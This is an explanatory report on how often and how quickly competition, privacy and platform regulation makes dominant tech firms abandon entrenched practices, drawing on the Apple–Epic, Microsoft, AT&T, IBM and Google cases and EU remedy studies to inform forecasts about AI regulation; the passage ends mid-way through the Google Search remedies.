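# How often regulation reverses entrenched technology business practices, and how fast

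## What counts as a reversal and how its speed is measured

Large technology firms often earn money from practices that rivals, users or officials object to, such as tracking people across websites, tying one product to another, or taking a share of every payment inside an app. A practice is entrenched when a dominant firm has followed it for years and the firm's products, contracts or revenue depend on it. Governments and courts sometimes force firms to give up entrenched practices, using competition law, privacy law and, more recently, statutes aimed at digital platforms. How often they succeed, and after how many years, is relevant to forecasting AI regulation because lawmakers may try to impose a late constraint, meaning a binding limit on AI developers that arrives after the practice it limits is established and profitable.

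Successful reversals are hard to count because a company can allow what an order requires but make it unprofitable to use. Apple keeps 30% of most digital purchases inside iPhone apps. In September 2021, in a lawsuit by the game developer Epic Games, a federal judge in California ordered Apple to let developers link from their apps to outside payment pages. The order took effect in January 2024. Apple allowed the links but charged up to 27% on purchases made through them. Processing a payment cost developers more than the remaining 3%, so a developer paying the full rate would lose money by using a link. Apple had expected this, according to the rulings in Apple's *Appendix to Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Mandate* (2026). By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use a link.

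Whether regulation appears to have worked can depend on whether we look at legal orders or company income. The judge's 2021 order against Apple could have been counted as a success when it was issued, but judged by Apple's income, it had still not worked in early 2024. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and barred its fee on link-out purchases. *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (Indie Tooling, 2026) reports that Apple was still charging nothing on these purchases in the United States in mid-November 2026, though a court may yet approve a new rate. Measuring whether apps have become cheaper requires different evidence.

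### Four outcomes

A formal order is a binding law, judgment, decision or settlement that requires the practice to end or change. A fine without such a requirement does not qualify. A formal order is the easy one to establish because the text is dated, and the only checks needed are that it covers the practice and that no higher court has struck it down.

Nominal compliance means that the firm changes its terms or product to fit the order's wording but keeps most of the practice's value. Identifying it requires checking what the alternative costs a customer after all fees, how many customers use it, and how the firm's revenue changes. Low take-up is weak evidence on its own, since it can have other explanations. Apple, for example, argued in 2024 that developers needed more time. Internal documents are far better evidence, but outsiders seldom get them. The judge in the Epic case obtained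 Apple's only by ordering the company to produce them, after a first hearing had left her doubting its account. They showed that Apple had compared a plan with no fee and tight restrictions on links against one with a 27% fee and looser restrictions, then adopted the fee with the tight restrictions. Few cases will be that clear. "Most of the value" is also a matter of judgement, and reasonable people will disagree about a firm that keeps about half.

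American judges may not be free to punish this kind of behaviour. In *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the US Supreme Court is considering whether a court can hold a firm in contempt for violating an injunction's "spirit" when the text doesn't mention the conduct. The justices will hear argument on 11 January 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Epic wants Apple punished for following letter but not spirit* (2026). If Apple wins, nominal compliance with a loosely worded order will presumably become safer in the United States.

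A case counts as a reversal when it reaches real change, meaning that the firm stops the practice, or stops earning from it, in the place the order covers. The evidence is the firm's current terms, its accounts, and outside tests of the product. The place matters because firms can change their terms in one country and keep them the same elsewhere. The date of the observation also matters because Apple's zero fee, for example, changes what the company earns today but could lapse.

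The intended effect is the result the order was meant to produce, such as more competition or less tracking. Evidence for it comes from market data on prices, market shares, new entrants and the amount of data that firms collect, ideally compared with somewhere the order did not apply. A firm may comply fully and still keep all its customers, and a new technology sometimes revives competition when the order had little to do with it. A reversal is therefore counted whether or not the intended effect follows. The OECD's *Remedies and commitments in abuse cases* similarly gives remedies two aims, to stop the abusive conduct and to create conditions in which competition can return.

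Published figures are not always based on these distinctions. *Fixing the Fix* explains that researchers who reviewed two decades of remedies for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, counted a remedy as implemented if the firm formally complied, and as effective if it achieved its intended market outcome. Neither measure quite shows how often firms reverse a practice. Formal compliance can include nominal compliance, so an implementation rate is roughly an upper limit on the rate of real change. An effectiveness rate will often be too low, because it leaves out firms that truly stopped the practice but whose markets did not respond.

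### Two clocks

Speed needs two measurements. The delay to order is the time from the first official complaint, lawsuit or bill to the formal order. The delay to change is the time from the same starting point to real change in the business practice. If a regulator opens a case without a complaint, it makes sense to measure both delays from the opening of the case.

The date of a formal order is the day a judge, agency or legislature issued it, even if an appeal then suspends it. Epic's injunction took effect 28 months after it was issued, and those months count toward the delay to change.

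Where one starts the clock makes a large difference. Take an invented platform that requires every shop on it to use the platform's own payment service:

| Year | Event | Years since complaint | Years since proceedings opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | The platform introduces the rule | – | – |
| 2014 | A rival complains to the regulator | 0 | – |
| 2018 | The regulator opens formal proceedings | 4 | 0 |
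| 2022 | The regulator orders the platform to drop the rule | 8 | 4 |
| 2023 | The platform drops the rule and adds a fee of nearly equal value | 9 | 5 |
| 2026 | After a second decision, the platform drops the fee | 12 | 8 |

The order came eight years after the complaint and four years after proceedings opened. Both figures are accurate, though an agency describing its own speed would probably prefer the second. The complaint is the better starting point here because the platform kept collecting money while the complaint awaited action. However, complaints are sometimes confidential, and the first one may be vague or concern something slightly different. Counting from 2010 would add four years, but those years measure how long it took anyone to object.

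The row for 2023 is also easy to misread. An observer who took the new terms at face value would stop the second clock at nine years, but the true delay to change is twelve. An observer writing in 2025 could say only that the delay was at least eleven years. A case still unresolved at the time of the count is called censored. Leaving out censored cases makes regulation look quicker than it is, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

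Delay also affects the outcome, because a slow case can end in a genuine reversal that helps hardly anyone. The Commission's researchers found that some interventions came after the competitive harm was done, and the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025) concludes that competition becomes harder to restore the longer an authority takes.

### How a practice comes under challenge

In an antitrust suit, a government agency must persuade a judge before anything changes. Elsewhere, notably in the EU, a regulator can investigate and issue the decision itself, and the firm must then go to court to overturn it. A legislature can pass a new law, which may cover many firms at once and does not require proof that any of them broke an older one. Rivals, customers and developers can bring private lawsuits, as Epic did. Any of these disputes may also end in a settlement.

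Imposed remedies and settlements both count as formal orders if they bind the firm. The OECD lists undertakings, consent agreements, and consent orders or decrees as names for settlements, which in European cases are usually called commitments. An authority that imposes a remedy has usually found a violation first. According to an OECD roundtable summary, a firm that offers commitments does not have to admit guilt and, in most places, pays no fine. Commitments may come faster because the firm has agreed to them, but a firm that drafts its own terms can also include loopholes.

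Kovacic and Hyman (2022), in *Regulating Big Tech*, report that many commentators see rules written in advance as faster and more comprehensive than lawsuits. They quote the litigator Bruce Bromley, who recalled in 1958 that early in his career he had found he could drag out even a very simple case for the defendant "almost to infinity". Kovacic and Hyman, both law professors, worked at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, when it created the 2003 Do Not Call rule, which lets people block unwanted sales calls. They judge that rule a considerable success, but still advise anyone writing rules for technology platforms to expect litigation and adaptive responses from the firms. A statute can therefore lead to an order sooner without doing much to reduce the litigation and adaptive responses that follow.

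### Four bodies of law

The Sherman Act of 1890, the core of US antitrust law, bans monopolisation and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. To prove monopolisation, the plaintiff must show that the firm gained or kept its monopoly by excluding rivals; size or a better product is not enough. The Department of Justice enforces the act in federal court, states and injured private parties can also sue, and the FTC brings similar cases under its own statute. If the firm loses, the judge decides on a remedy, often after separate hearings, and appeals can follow. State law claims sometimes succeed where Sherman Act claims fail. For example, Epic's antitrust claims against Apple failed, but the order on payment links rests on California's unfair competition law.

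EU competition law is based on two treaty articles. Article 101 covers agreements that restrict competition, and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position, which includes most of the practices at issue here. The European Commission investigates and decides cases, and can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. It can also impose remedies under Regulation 1/2003, the law that governs enforcement. *How effective have EU antitrust remedies been under Regulation 1/2003* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025) discusses the results. Firms can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, and then in the Court of Justice on points of law. National competition authorities apply the same two articles.

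The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since May 2018. An organisation that handles personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, necessity for a contract, or a legitimate interest that the person's own rights do not outweigh. Disputes about advertising are often about which basis a company may rely on. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation. When a firm operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main EU establishment normally takes the lead. For several of the largest American firms, that is the Irish authority. Authorities can order a firm to stop using data in a certain way, and can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the regulation aims to protect people's control over their data, its success should not be judged by whether competition increases.

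The Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the EU adopted in 2022, applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms through which businesses reach their customers. The Commission designates gatekeepers mainly by size, and each must then follow a list of obligations and prohibitions. The Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm in each case, which it would have to do under Article 102. The first gatekeepers had to comply from March 2024. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated violations. Kovacic and Hyman point out that the act borrows heavily from EU competition law. The same practice can therefore appear in both an Article 102 case and a DMA case, and it would be counted twice if the overlap were missed.

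### Kinds of remedy

A behavioural remedy governs how a firm acts, such as by requiring it to share data or drop a contract term. A structural remedy changes what the firm owns, for instance through the sale of a division. Firms can offer either kind as a commitment, or authorities can impose it. When counting reversals, the main difference is how easily each kind can be verified. A sale happens on a specific date and is hard to fake, while a duty to treat rivals fairly needs continual monitoring and leaves much more room for nominal compliance. A structural remedy can still miss its intended effect if the new owner does not compete.

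An interim measure is a temporary order that applies while a case is being decided. The *Checklist for the effective use of interim measures* (2026), published by the ICN, a worldwide network of competition authorities, describes these measures as a way to preserve competition until the decision on the merits. They can stop a practice years before a final ruling. But a firm that pauses a practice under an interim measure and resumes it when the measure ends has not reversed it, so the date of the pause cannot be used as the date of reversal.

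### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a defined set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If regulators had ordered ten platforms to open their payment systems and four had actually done so, the base rate of reversal in that class would be four in ten.

A forecaster wants the base rate before reading about a new case, largely because anyone who starts with the details ends up rating how persuasive the story is. The file on any live dispute is full of reasons to expect one result or the other, such as a furious minister, formidable company lawyers or damning leaked emails. Many past disputes had similar files, including some in which nothing changed. Starting with the base rate gives the forecaster an initial estimate, and each adjustment to it then needs a reason.

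Kovacic and Hyman consider both a case's own calendar and the duration of older cases. The US government's 2020 lawsuit against Google was then due for trial in September 2023, with appeals likely afterwards, so they conclude that a final resolution is unlikely before 2026. They also cite the Commission's cases against Google, which were more than ten years old and still in litigation, and its proceedings against Intel, which had begun 15 years earlier. The calendar gives a minimum because it assumes no delays, and the older cases show that delays do occur. However, Kovacic and Hyman chose those older cases to illustrate slowness, and a couple of notorious examples can't establish how long cases typically take.

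Researchers need a rule for which cases belong in the reference class, and they need to set it before looking at the results. A narrow class, such as orders against dominant app stores, contains similar cases but very few of them. A broad class, such as every competition remedy in any industry, gives a more stable estimate, but its firms may have little in common with a software platform. No formula settles this trade-off, so it makes sense to try more than one class and see how much the estimate changes.

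The starting population matters at least as much. The reversal rate can be the share of formal orders, of official challenges, or of all entrenched practices, including those nobody ever challenged, that ended in real change. The same reversals make up a smaller fraction of each successive group, because many challenges never produce an order and many practices are never challenged. For a limit on AI developers that no legislature or court has yet imposed, the success rate among formal orders is too high a starting point, because using it assumes that an order will be issued.

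## Statistics on antitrust remedies

Most published statistics on remedies cover only cases that ended in a formal order. The most detailed set comes from the European Commission's review of its own antitrust remedies, for which it hired lawyers and economists. Older American counts go back to 1890 and cover many more cases, but very few against technology firms.

### The Commission's review of its own remedies

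For *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (2025), Sciaudone, Neri and colleagues collected all the European Commission's antitrust decisions from January 2003 to December 2022, except those on cartels (secret agreements between rivals, for instance to fix prices). Of the 108 decisions, 57 were prohibitions and 51 made firms' commitments binding.

About 80% of the 57 prohibitions were bare cease-and-desist orders, which require a firm to stop infringing the law but don't specify further steps. Of the other 12, only one imposed a structural remedy, on the Austrian recycling company ARA. This is partly because EU law lets the Commission impose a structural remedy only if no behavioural remedy would work equally well, or if the behavioural one would burden the firm more. This restriction does not apply to commitments, but structural remedies were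 unusual there too. Kar, Dewald and Noelanders (2025), in *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies*, count 38 sets of purely behavioural commitments, six structural ones, all from energy companies, and seven that mixed the two, for example by making airlines give up airport slots.

The researchers then chose twelve cases to study closely. They set aside the bare cease-and-desist orders, so the review contains no evidence on how well the Commission's most common kind of prohibition works. They also dropped decisions that the EU courts had annulled or were still reviewing. This removed five of the twelve prohibitions that were more detailed, including three against Google over shopping search, Android and its AdSense advertising business.

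That left seven prohibitions and 49 commitment decisions. The Commission's contract required the researchers to study at least five prohibitions and seven commitment decisions. Two of the researchers write on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog that picking the five most important prohibitions was straightforward. For the commitments, the team built an index of importance from factors such as the length of the decision and how often people had downloaded it. They chose the highest-scoring decisions while making sure the sample covered different years, industries and types of remedy. This is a sensible way to learn about big cases, but the sample is not random, so the results may not hold for the 42 commitment decisions they left out.

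For each case, the researchers interviewed the Commission officials who had handled it, questioned the firms that had to comply as well as their customers and competitors, and searched public sources. They conducted 60 oral or written interviews in total, according to *Study on the effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies* (Arenas, 2025), a presentation by one of the co-authors. Everyone interviewed had some stake in the answer. Firms would like to be judged compliant, their rivals may want a tougher order, and officials would presumably prefer their own remedy to have worked. The researchers tried to balance these perspectives, but the ratings are qualitative judgements. Arenas says a more rigorous quantitative analysis would have limited the team to far fewer cases.

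Each remedy received one rating for implementation, meaning formal compliance, and one for effectiveness, judged against the aim in the Commission's decision. The Microsoft case contained two separate remedies, so twelve cases produced thirteen rows:

| Case and year of decision | Route | Remedy | Implementation | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, tying (2004) | Prohibition | Untie a product | Full | None |
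| Microsoft, interoperability (2004) | Prohibition | Give access to technical information | Partial | Partial |
| Mastercard (2007) | Prohibition | Cap fees between banks | None | None |
| Rambus (2009) | Commitment | Cap patent royalties | Full | Partial |
| British Airways, American Airlines and Iberia (2010) | Commitment | Release airport slots | Partial | Partial |
| ENI (2010) | Commitment | Divestiture | Full | Partial |
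| E-books (2012) | Commitment | Change contracts | Full | Partial |
| Deutsche Bahn (2013) | Commitment | Open infrastructure and separate operations | Full | Full |
| Motorola (2014) | Prohibition | Remove contract clauses | Full | Full |
| ARA (2016) | Prohibition | Divest part of the business | Full | Full |
| AB InBev (2019) | Prohibition | Label beer in several languages | Full | Full |
| Broadcom (2020) | Commitment | Remove contract clauses | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
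| Aspen (2021) | Commitment | Cap medicine prices | Full | Full |

Of the twelve remedies with a verdict, firms fully implemented nine, and five were fully effective. The share that led to real change probably lies between those two figures. The airline and Aspen obligations were still in force when the researchers finished, so those two verdicts could change.

A remedy with a modest aim is also more likely to earn a good rating. The co-authors note that if the Commission wanted only to stop the infringing conduct, implementing the remedy is enough to make it effective, but if it also wanted to revive competition, even full compliance might not be enough. Two remedies rated "full" may therefore have achieved quite different things.

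The finding that has attracted the most attention is that behavioural remedies performed worst. A second article on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog reports that structural remedies were always implemented and generally effective. But there were only two, ARA and ENI, and ENI's was only partially effective. Among the purely behavioural remedies with a verdict, three of eight were fully effective, compared with two of four for the structural and mixed remedies combined. If one more behavioural remedy had been rated fully effective, the two rates would be equal. These ratings therefore add little to the other good reasons for expecting a sale to be easier to police than a rule of conduct.

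Firms seem to comply more fully with remedies they offer, known as commitments, than with imposed ones, but neither type is clearly more effective. Firms fully implemented five of the six rated commitments and four of the six imposed remedies. Two of those commitments were fully effective, compared with three of the imposed remedies. However, both complete failures, Mastercard and the Microsoft tying remedy, were imposed.

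The strongest pattern in the table is improvement over time. None of the seven remedies from before 2013 was fully effective, while all five rated remedies from 2013 onwards were. The researchers suggest that the Commission got better at designing remedies, which is plausible. But they left out the three Google decisions from 2017, 2018 and 2019, which were against a dominant technology firm with a great deal of revenue at stake. Poor ratings for those decisions would have made the improvement look much smaller.

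### The technology cases

Five of the rated remedies concerned technology firms or digital markets: the two Microsoft remedies, Rambus, E-books and Motorola. Four of the five were fully implemented, but only Motorola's was fully effective. Of the other seven remedies in the table, four were fully effective.

These failures happened in different ways. Microsoft fully implemented its tying remedy, but the remedy achieved nothing, making it the clearest example in the table of compliance without success. According to the second Kluwer article, the technical documents that Microsoft had to share with rivals in its interoperability case were at first incomplete and unusable, and meaningful compliance took years of litigation. Rambus, which licenses memory-chip patents, kept to its royalty cap, but the market had already adapted to its earlier pricing and prices fell by less than expected. Motorola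 only had to remove clauses from contracts, arguably a smaller concession than redesigning a product or giving up a major source of income.

The one-in-five success rate for technology remedies is a weak basis for forecasting. Four of the five remedies date from 2012 or earlier, when no remedy in any industry earned a full rating. The poor record could reflect the difficulty of regulating technology or the Commission's inexperience at the time, and five remedies are too few to separate the two explanations. The sample also includes no app store, search engine or social network.

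### How long EU proceedings take

According to the second Kluwer article, the remedies study found that prohibition proceedings took about 45 months on average and commitment proceedings about 26 months. The article does not specify when either period starts.

*Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004* (Steppe, Devroe and colleagues, 2024) measured the same kinds of proceedings for the Commission and found longer durations. It counted from the formal complaint or the first investigative step, whichever came first. Prohibitions outside cartel cases took 5.0 years on average (about 60 months), and commitment decisions took 4.1 years (about 49 months). Prohibitions for abuse of dominance, the category closest to the practices at issue here, took 5.6 years.

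The two studies cover nearly the same period, so differences in the cases they cover are unlikely to explain a gap of 15 months for prohibitions and 23 for commitments. The shorter figures probably start when the Commission formally opened proceedings, often long after it had begun to investigate. Steppe and colleagues considered that starting point, but the Commission's competition department did not think it reflected the length of a case. Their figures are the better measure of the delay before an order.

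Even so, these averages are probably too low. Steppe and colleagues classed investigations that began with an informal complaint as ones the Commission had started itself, so the averages omit any time between the complaint and the first investigative step. A fuller count might look more like the 17 prohibitions that followed a formal complaint, which took 6.8 years on average, with a median of 7.2 years, though cases with formal complaints may simply be harder. The averages also exclude investigations still open at the end of 2022.

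Steppe and colleagues found court challenges to 98 of the 163 prohibition decisions in their data, which include cartel cases, but to only six of the 52 commitment decisions. Third parties brought all six. A firm that negotiates a commitment therefore usually gives up the years of litigation that might follow a prohibition. Measured by when a practice actually changes, the advantage of commitments is probably larger than the difference of about a year between the two averages.

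Steppe and colleagues asked lawyers who work on these cases about the length of proceedings. Of the 169 outside and in-house lawyers who answered, 66% said proceedings took longer than they would prefer, and 6% thought the length appropriate. Their explanations for the length included complex markets, huge amounts of data and the Commission's limited staff.

### Interim measures and the Broadcom case

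Interim measures can shorten the wait. Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission order them in urgent cases if it finds a prima facie infringement and a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Between May 2004 and the end of 2022, the Commission ordered them once, against the chipmaker Broadcom.

Kar and colleagues draw two explanations for the rare use of interim measures from the remedies study. Officials have to prove that the harm would be irreparable, a standard many consider too high. In 2001 the EU's General Court suspended interim measures against the data company IMS Health because it did not think the harm met that test, and the Commission adopted no others for 18 years. The procedure is also as burdensome as the one for a prohibition decision, so an agency with limited staff may well put its effort into the final decision instead.

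National authorities also rarely impose interim measures, though they do so slightly more often than the Commission, which has been especially reluctant. Among 1,470 decisions under EU competition law by national authorities, including the UK's until January 2020, Steppe and colleagues counted 51 that only imposed interim measures, or about 3.5%.

In October 2019 the Commission ordered Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity terms in its customer contracts, 11.7 months after the first step in the investigation. According to Mondaq's *Commission imposes its first interim measure decision against Broadcom for 18 years*, the Commission feared that rivals might be eliminated or marginalised before the case ended, because customers were about to put many contracts out to tender. Broadcom challenged the order in court, then withdrew the challenge.

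A year later, on 7 October 2020, the case ended with negotiated commitments. Crofts (2020) reported in *'Stricter' Broadcom remedies may herald new EU antitrust playbook* that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, credited the interim measures with focusing attention on a settlement. The whole case took just under two years, less than half the average for commitment decisions.

The remedies study recommends using interim measures more often in urgent cases, especially where the temporary order would resemble the likely final remedy. A firm that can continue a profitable practice during an investigation gains from every month of delay. An early order removes much of that gain, so the firm has less reason to prolong the case. The argument is persuasive, but Broadcom is the only Commission case of the period that tests it, and Vestager was not a neutral judge of her own decision.

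It is also unclear whether Broadcom's final commitments worked, and this is the only case in which the researchers could not reach a firm conclusion. The second Kluwer article describes a company, presumably Broadcom, that formally complied but had no independent monitor, and it reports that the key market players all refused to comment on whether the commitments had made any difference. The case shows that a regulator can quickly impose an order on a technology firm, but it is not evidence of real change.

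### American monopolisation cases since 1890

The American data are better suited to showing how often a government that wins a monopolisation case gets a break-up. Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, searched more than 4,000 entries in a set of published case abstracts. He found 423 monopolisation cases between 1890 and 1996 that the federal government had won or settled through a consent decree and that had the details he needed. Another 34 met his criteria but lacked those details.

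Of the 423 cases, 87 were criminal, and all 87 ended in fines, which are little evidence of reversals. In an earlier count of all kinds of antitrust crime, *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement*, Posner (1970) found prison sentences in only 26 of 536 convictions between 1890 and 1969. Most of those 26 cases involved violence or union misconduct.

The other 336 cases were civil. Crandall classed 172 as behavioural remedies and 69 as compulsory licensing, where a firm has to let others use its patents or other intellectual property. He counted the remaining 95 as structural, though in 32 of them the court only restricted which lines of business a firm could be in. The other 63 involved divestiture or dissolution.

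Few of those 63 resembled the break-up of a large technology company. In 43, competitors had coordinated prices or divided a market, and the remedy was often to dissolve the trade association they had used to do it. Another 17 centred on mergers and acquisitions, where a court could separate businesses that had once been independent. Only three, fewer than one in a hundred of the civil victories and settlements, involved a single firm accused of neither. The government filed these cases against IBM in 1952, the Kansas City Star newspaper in 1953 and AT&T in 1974.

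Judges had practical reasons to be cautious about breaking up companies. In the case the government filed against United Shoe Machinery in 1947, the trial judge refused to break up the company partly because it had only one plant. Fifteen years after his refusal, the company had to spin off some assets.

Crandall also looked at what happened after nine major cases and concluded that only the break-up of AT&T had clearly increased competition. He argued that a simple regulatory rule could have achieved the same result even in that case. He disclosed that he had consulted for Microsoft, which was then fighting a court order to split it in two. Readers can check his counts fairly easily because he lists all 95 structural cases, but his judgements about their effects are more open to dispute.

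In *Does Antitrust Policy Improve Consumer Welfare?*, Crandall and Winston (2003) examined six landmark government victories: Standard Oil, American Tobacco, Alcoa, Paramount, United Shoe Machinery and AT&T. They found little evidence of lower prices or other consumer benefits after the remedies. For example, after a court divided American Tobacco's cigarette business among three companies in 1911, those companies competed through advertising rather than price, and the industry's rate of profit stayed about the same.

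For Standard Oil, the paper reports a regression of annual crude oil prices from 1889 to 1917, controlling for several influences on supply and demand. Prices were slightly higher after the 1911 break-up, but not significantly so (coefficient 0.50, t-statistic 0.88). With only six years of data after the break-up, the test could easily have missed a real effect. The paper's stronger evidence is that Standard's share of American refining capacity had already fallen from 82% in 1899 to 64% in 1911, so new competitors had eroded its position well before the court acted.

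Crandall and Winston measured whether the order had its intended effect, not whether Standard Oil obeyed it. The trust did split into 38 companies, although the Rockefeller family kept control of them.

Replying in the same issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, the economist Jonathan Baker argued that antitrust enforcement is worth far more than it costs, largely because it deters firms that no agency sues. Crandall and Winston had found little evidence of such deterrence. Comparing prices before and after a single case can't resolve this disagreement, because any deterrent effect would mostly appear in other industries.

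Crandall's count of 423 cases stops in 1996, before the government's main monopolisation case against Microsoft and before any against an internet platform. It also leaves out every case the government lost or abandoned. In 1969, for example, the Department of Justice again sued IBM, then the dominant technology firm, this time for monopolising the computer industry. It dropped the case in 1982 without obtaining an order. By then, IBM no longer sold any of the products it had offered when the case began.

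## Antitrust cases from AT&T to Google

Since 1969, the US government has sought to break up a dominant technology firm in six major antitrust cases that have reached a result. It sued IBM, AT&T, Microsoft and Meta once each, and Google twice. Only AT&T was broken up, but some of the other firms had to give up profitable practices, and the European Commission forced further changes on Microsoft. Counting only break-ups would therefore understate what these cases achieved.

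### AT&T

In the early 1970s AT&T carried most American telephone calls. It owned 22 local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, and Western Electric, which made the equipment. A new long-distance carrier such as MCI could reach most customers only through AT&T's local lines, and AT&T made those connections hard to get. It also made it hard for customers to connect another firm's equipment. These tactics protected AT&T, which still took about 90% of American long-distance revenue in 1984.

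The Department of Justice had already tried once to split AT&T, in a 1949 suit to force the sale of Western Electric. That suit ended in 1956 with a settlement that left AT&T whole and kept it out of most unregulated businesses. In November 1974 the department sued again to make AT&T give up Western Electric and separate its long-distance network from its local companies.

The trial began in 1981. After the government presented its evidence, AT&T asked Judge Harold Greene to dismiss the case. He refused, writing that the evidence pointed to many violations over a long period. In January 1982 AT&T settled and agreed to give up its local telephone companies. In return, the government lifted the 1956 restrictions that had barred AT&T from selling computers. Greene approved the settlement, with changes, that August. On 1 January 1984 the local companies became seven independent regional firms,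 which had to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their lines. AT&T kept about $34 billion of its roughly $150 billion in assets.

After the breakup, AT&T no longer owned the local lines, so it could not use them against its long-distance rivals. Its share of long-distance revenue fell to roughly half by the mid-1990s. The case is an imperfect model for later ones because AT&T's local companies were already separate corporations, each with its own territory and staff, and because AT&T agreed to the split partly to enter the computer business.

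### IBM

When the Department of Justice sued IBM in January 1969, the firm had about 70% of the American computer market and annual revenue of about $7 billion. IBM charged one price for a computer and its software, training and technical support, so customers had little reason to buy software from anyone else. The government argued that this bundling, along with pricing aimed at particular rivals, had illegally preserved a monopoly. It wanted the court to split IBM into several competing companies.

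The IBM trial did not start until May 1975, and it took about 700 days in court. In January 1982, on the same day as the AT&T settlement, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division dropped the case, calling it without merit. The European Commission had more success with a narrower complaint. In 1980 it accused IBM of withholding technical information that makers of compatible equipment needed, and in 1984 IBM agreed to disclose that information sooner.

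### Microsoft in the United States

By the late 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Netscape's web browser threatened that position because developers could write programs for the browser instead of Windows. Microsoft built its own browser, Internet Explorer, into Windows and gave it away. Its contracts stopped computer makers from removing the browser's icon, and it rewarded internet providers for steering customers away from Netscape. These practices earned Microsoft almost nothing directly, but they protected its income from Windows.

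The Department of Justice and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998. In June 2000 the trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its other businesses, but he suspended the order while Microsoft appealed. A year later the appeals court upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly. It overturned the break-up because Jackson had held no proper hearing on the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters during the case, and because it had rejected part of his reasoning on liability. It told a new judge to consider whether Microsoft's conduct had contributed enough to its market position to justify a break-up.

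The new judge never had to rule on a break-up, because in September 2001 the Department of Justice, under a different administration, stopped asking for one. It settled with Microsoft that November, and the court approved the terms a year later. Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for promoting rival software, and had to let them hide its browser. It also had to disclose technical information that other firms' programs needed to work with Windows. Microsoft took so long to write usable documentation that the court extended parts of the settlement from 2007 to 2011.

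Microsoft's restrictive contracts ended, but Internet Explorer stayed in Windows, so the practice was only partly reversed. The change also came too late for Netscape, which had lost most of its users by 2002, when Internet Explorer had around 90% of the market.

### Microsoft in Europe

The European case began in December 1998, when Sun Microsystems complained that Microsoft was withholding information its rivals' servers needed to work properly with Windows computers. The Commission later added its own investigation into the media player that Microsoft included in Windows. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to share the server information and to offer a version of Windows without the media player.

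Microsoft complied with the order on the media player at almost no cost. It sold the version of Windows without the player at the same price as the full one, which the Commission's decision allowed, so hardly anyone wanted it. By spring 2006 Microsoft had sold fewer than 2,000 copies, about 0.005% of its European sales of Windows XP. This nominal compliance explains how the Commission's own study could later rate the remedy as fully implemented but wholly ineffective.

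The order on server information eventually worked, but rivals did not get the information on workable terms until October 2007, almost nine years after Sun complained. In July 2006 the Commission fined Microsoft a further €280.5 million for supplying inadequate documentation. Microsoft was also charging high royalties, at first almost 3% of a licensee's product revenue for the information alone. In October 2007, a month after losing its court challenge, it replaced that royalty with a single payment of €10,000. The Commission fined it another €899 million for the earlier royalties, a fine that a court later reduced to €860 million.

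The Commission settled a third dispute much faster. The Norwegian browser maker Opera complained in December 2007 that Microsoft was tying Internet Explorer to Windows. Two years later, Microsoft committed to show European users a screen for choosing among competing browsers. A Windows update dropped the screen in May 2011, and about 15 million people did not see it over the following 14 months. Microsoft called this a technical error, and the Commission fined the company €561 million. The commitment expired in December 2014, and Microsoft removed the screen. Internet Explorer lost much of its European market share during those five years, but it was also losing share in countries that never had the screen.

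The fines in the three disputes totaled about €2.2 billion. Microsoft could easily afford that, which may be why the first penalty did not make it comply.

### Google Search

Google pays phone makers, wireless carriers and browser companies a share of its advertising revenue to make it the default search engine. Its contracts used to make that position exclusive. According to the trial court's findings, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), Google was paying $26.3 billion a year by 2021, almost four times its other search costs combined. Apple received $20 billion in 2022. In 2009 and 2012, Apple had asked to be allowed to choose another default and still receive a share of revenue, but Google refused.

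About half of American searches went through the defaults that these contracts covered. More searches gave Google more data on what people click, which it used to improve its results and attract more searches. Google trained one part of its ranking system on 13 months of data. Microsoft's Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. A newer rival, Neeva, could answer 60% of queries from its own index but could not get good distribution, and it closed within four years of launching.

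The Department of Justice and eleven states sued Google in October 2020, and 38 other states and territories filed a related case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search text advertising. The government then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop paying to be the default search engine, and share data with competitors. Mehta ruled on these requests in September 2025 and entered a six-year final judgment on 5 December 2025.

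#### What the judgment requires

Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. Following precedent from the Microsoft litigation, he held that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He found the causal link closer than in Microsoft's case, but not close enough to justify a sale.

He also allowed Google to keep paying for defaults but limited the contracts. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* lists the limits. Google cannot stop a partner from distributing a rival search engine, browser or AI product. It cannot require a phone maker to install Search or Chrome in order to license another Google app, such as its app store. Default deals must end after one year and, according to Badini's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), cannot renew automatically. A company such as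 Apple can choose a different default for each device, or for private browsing.

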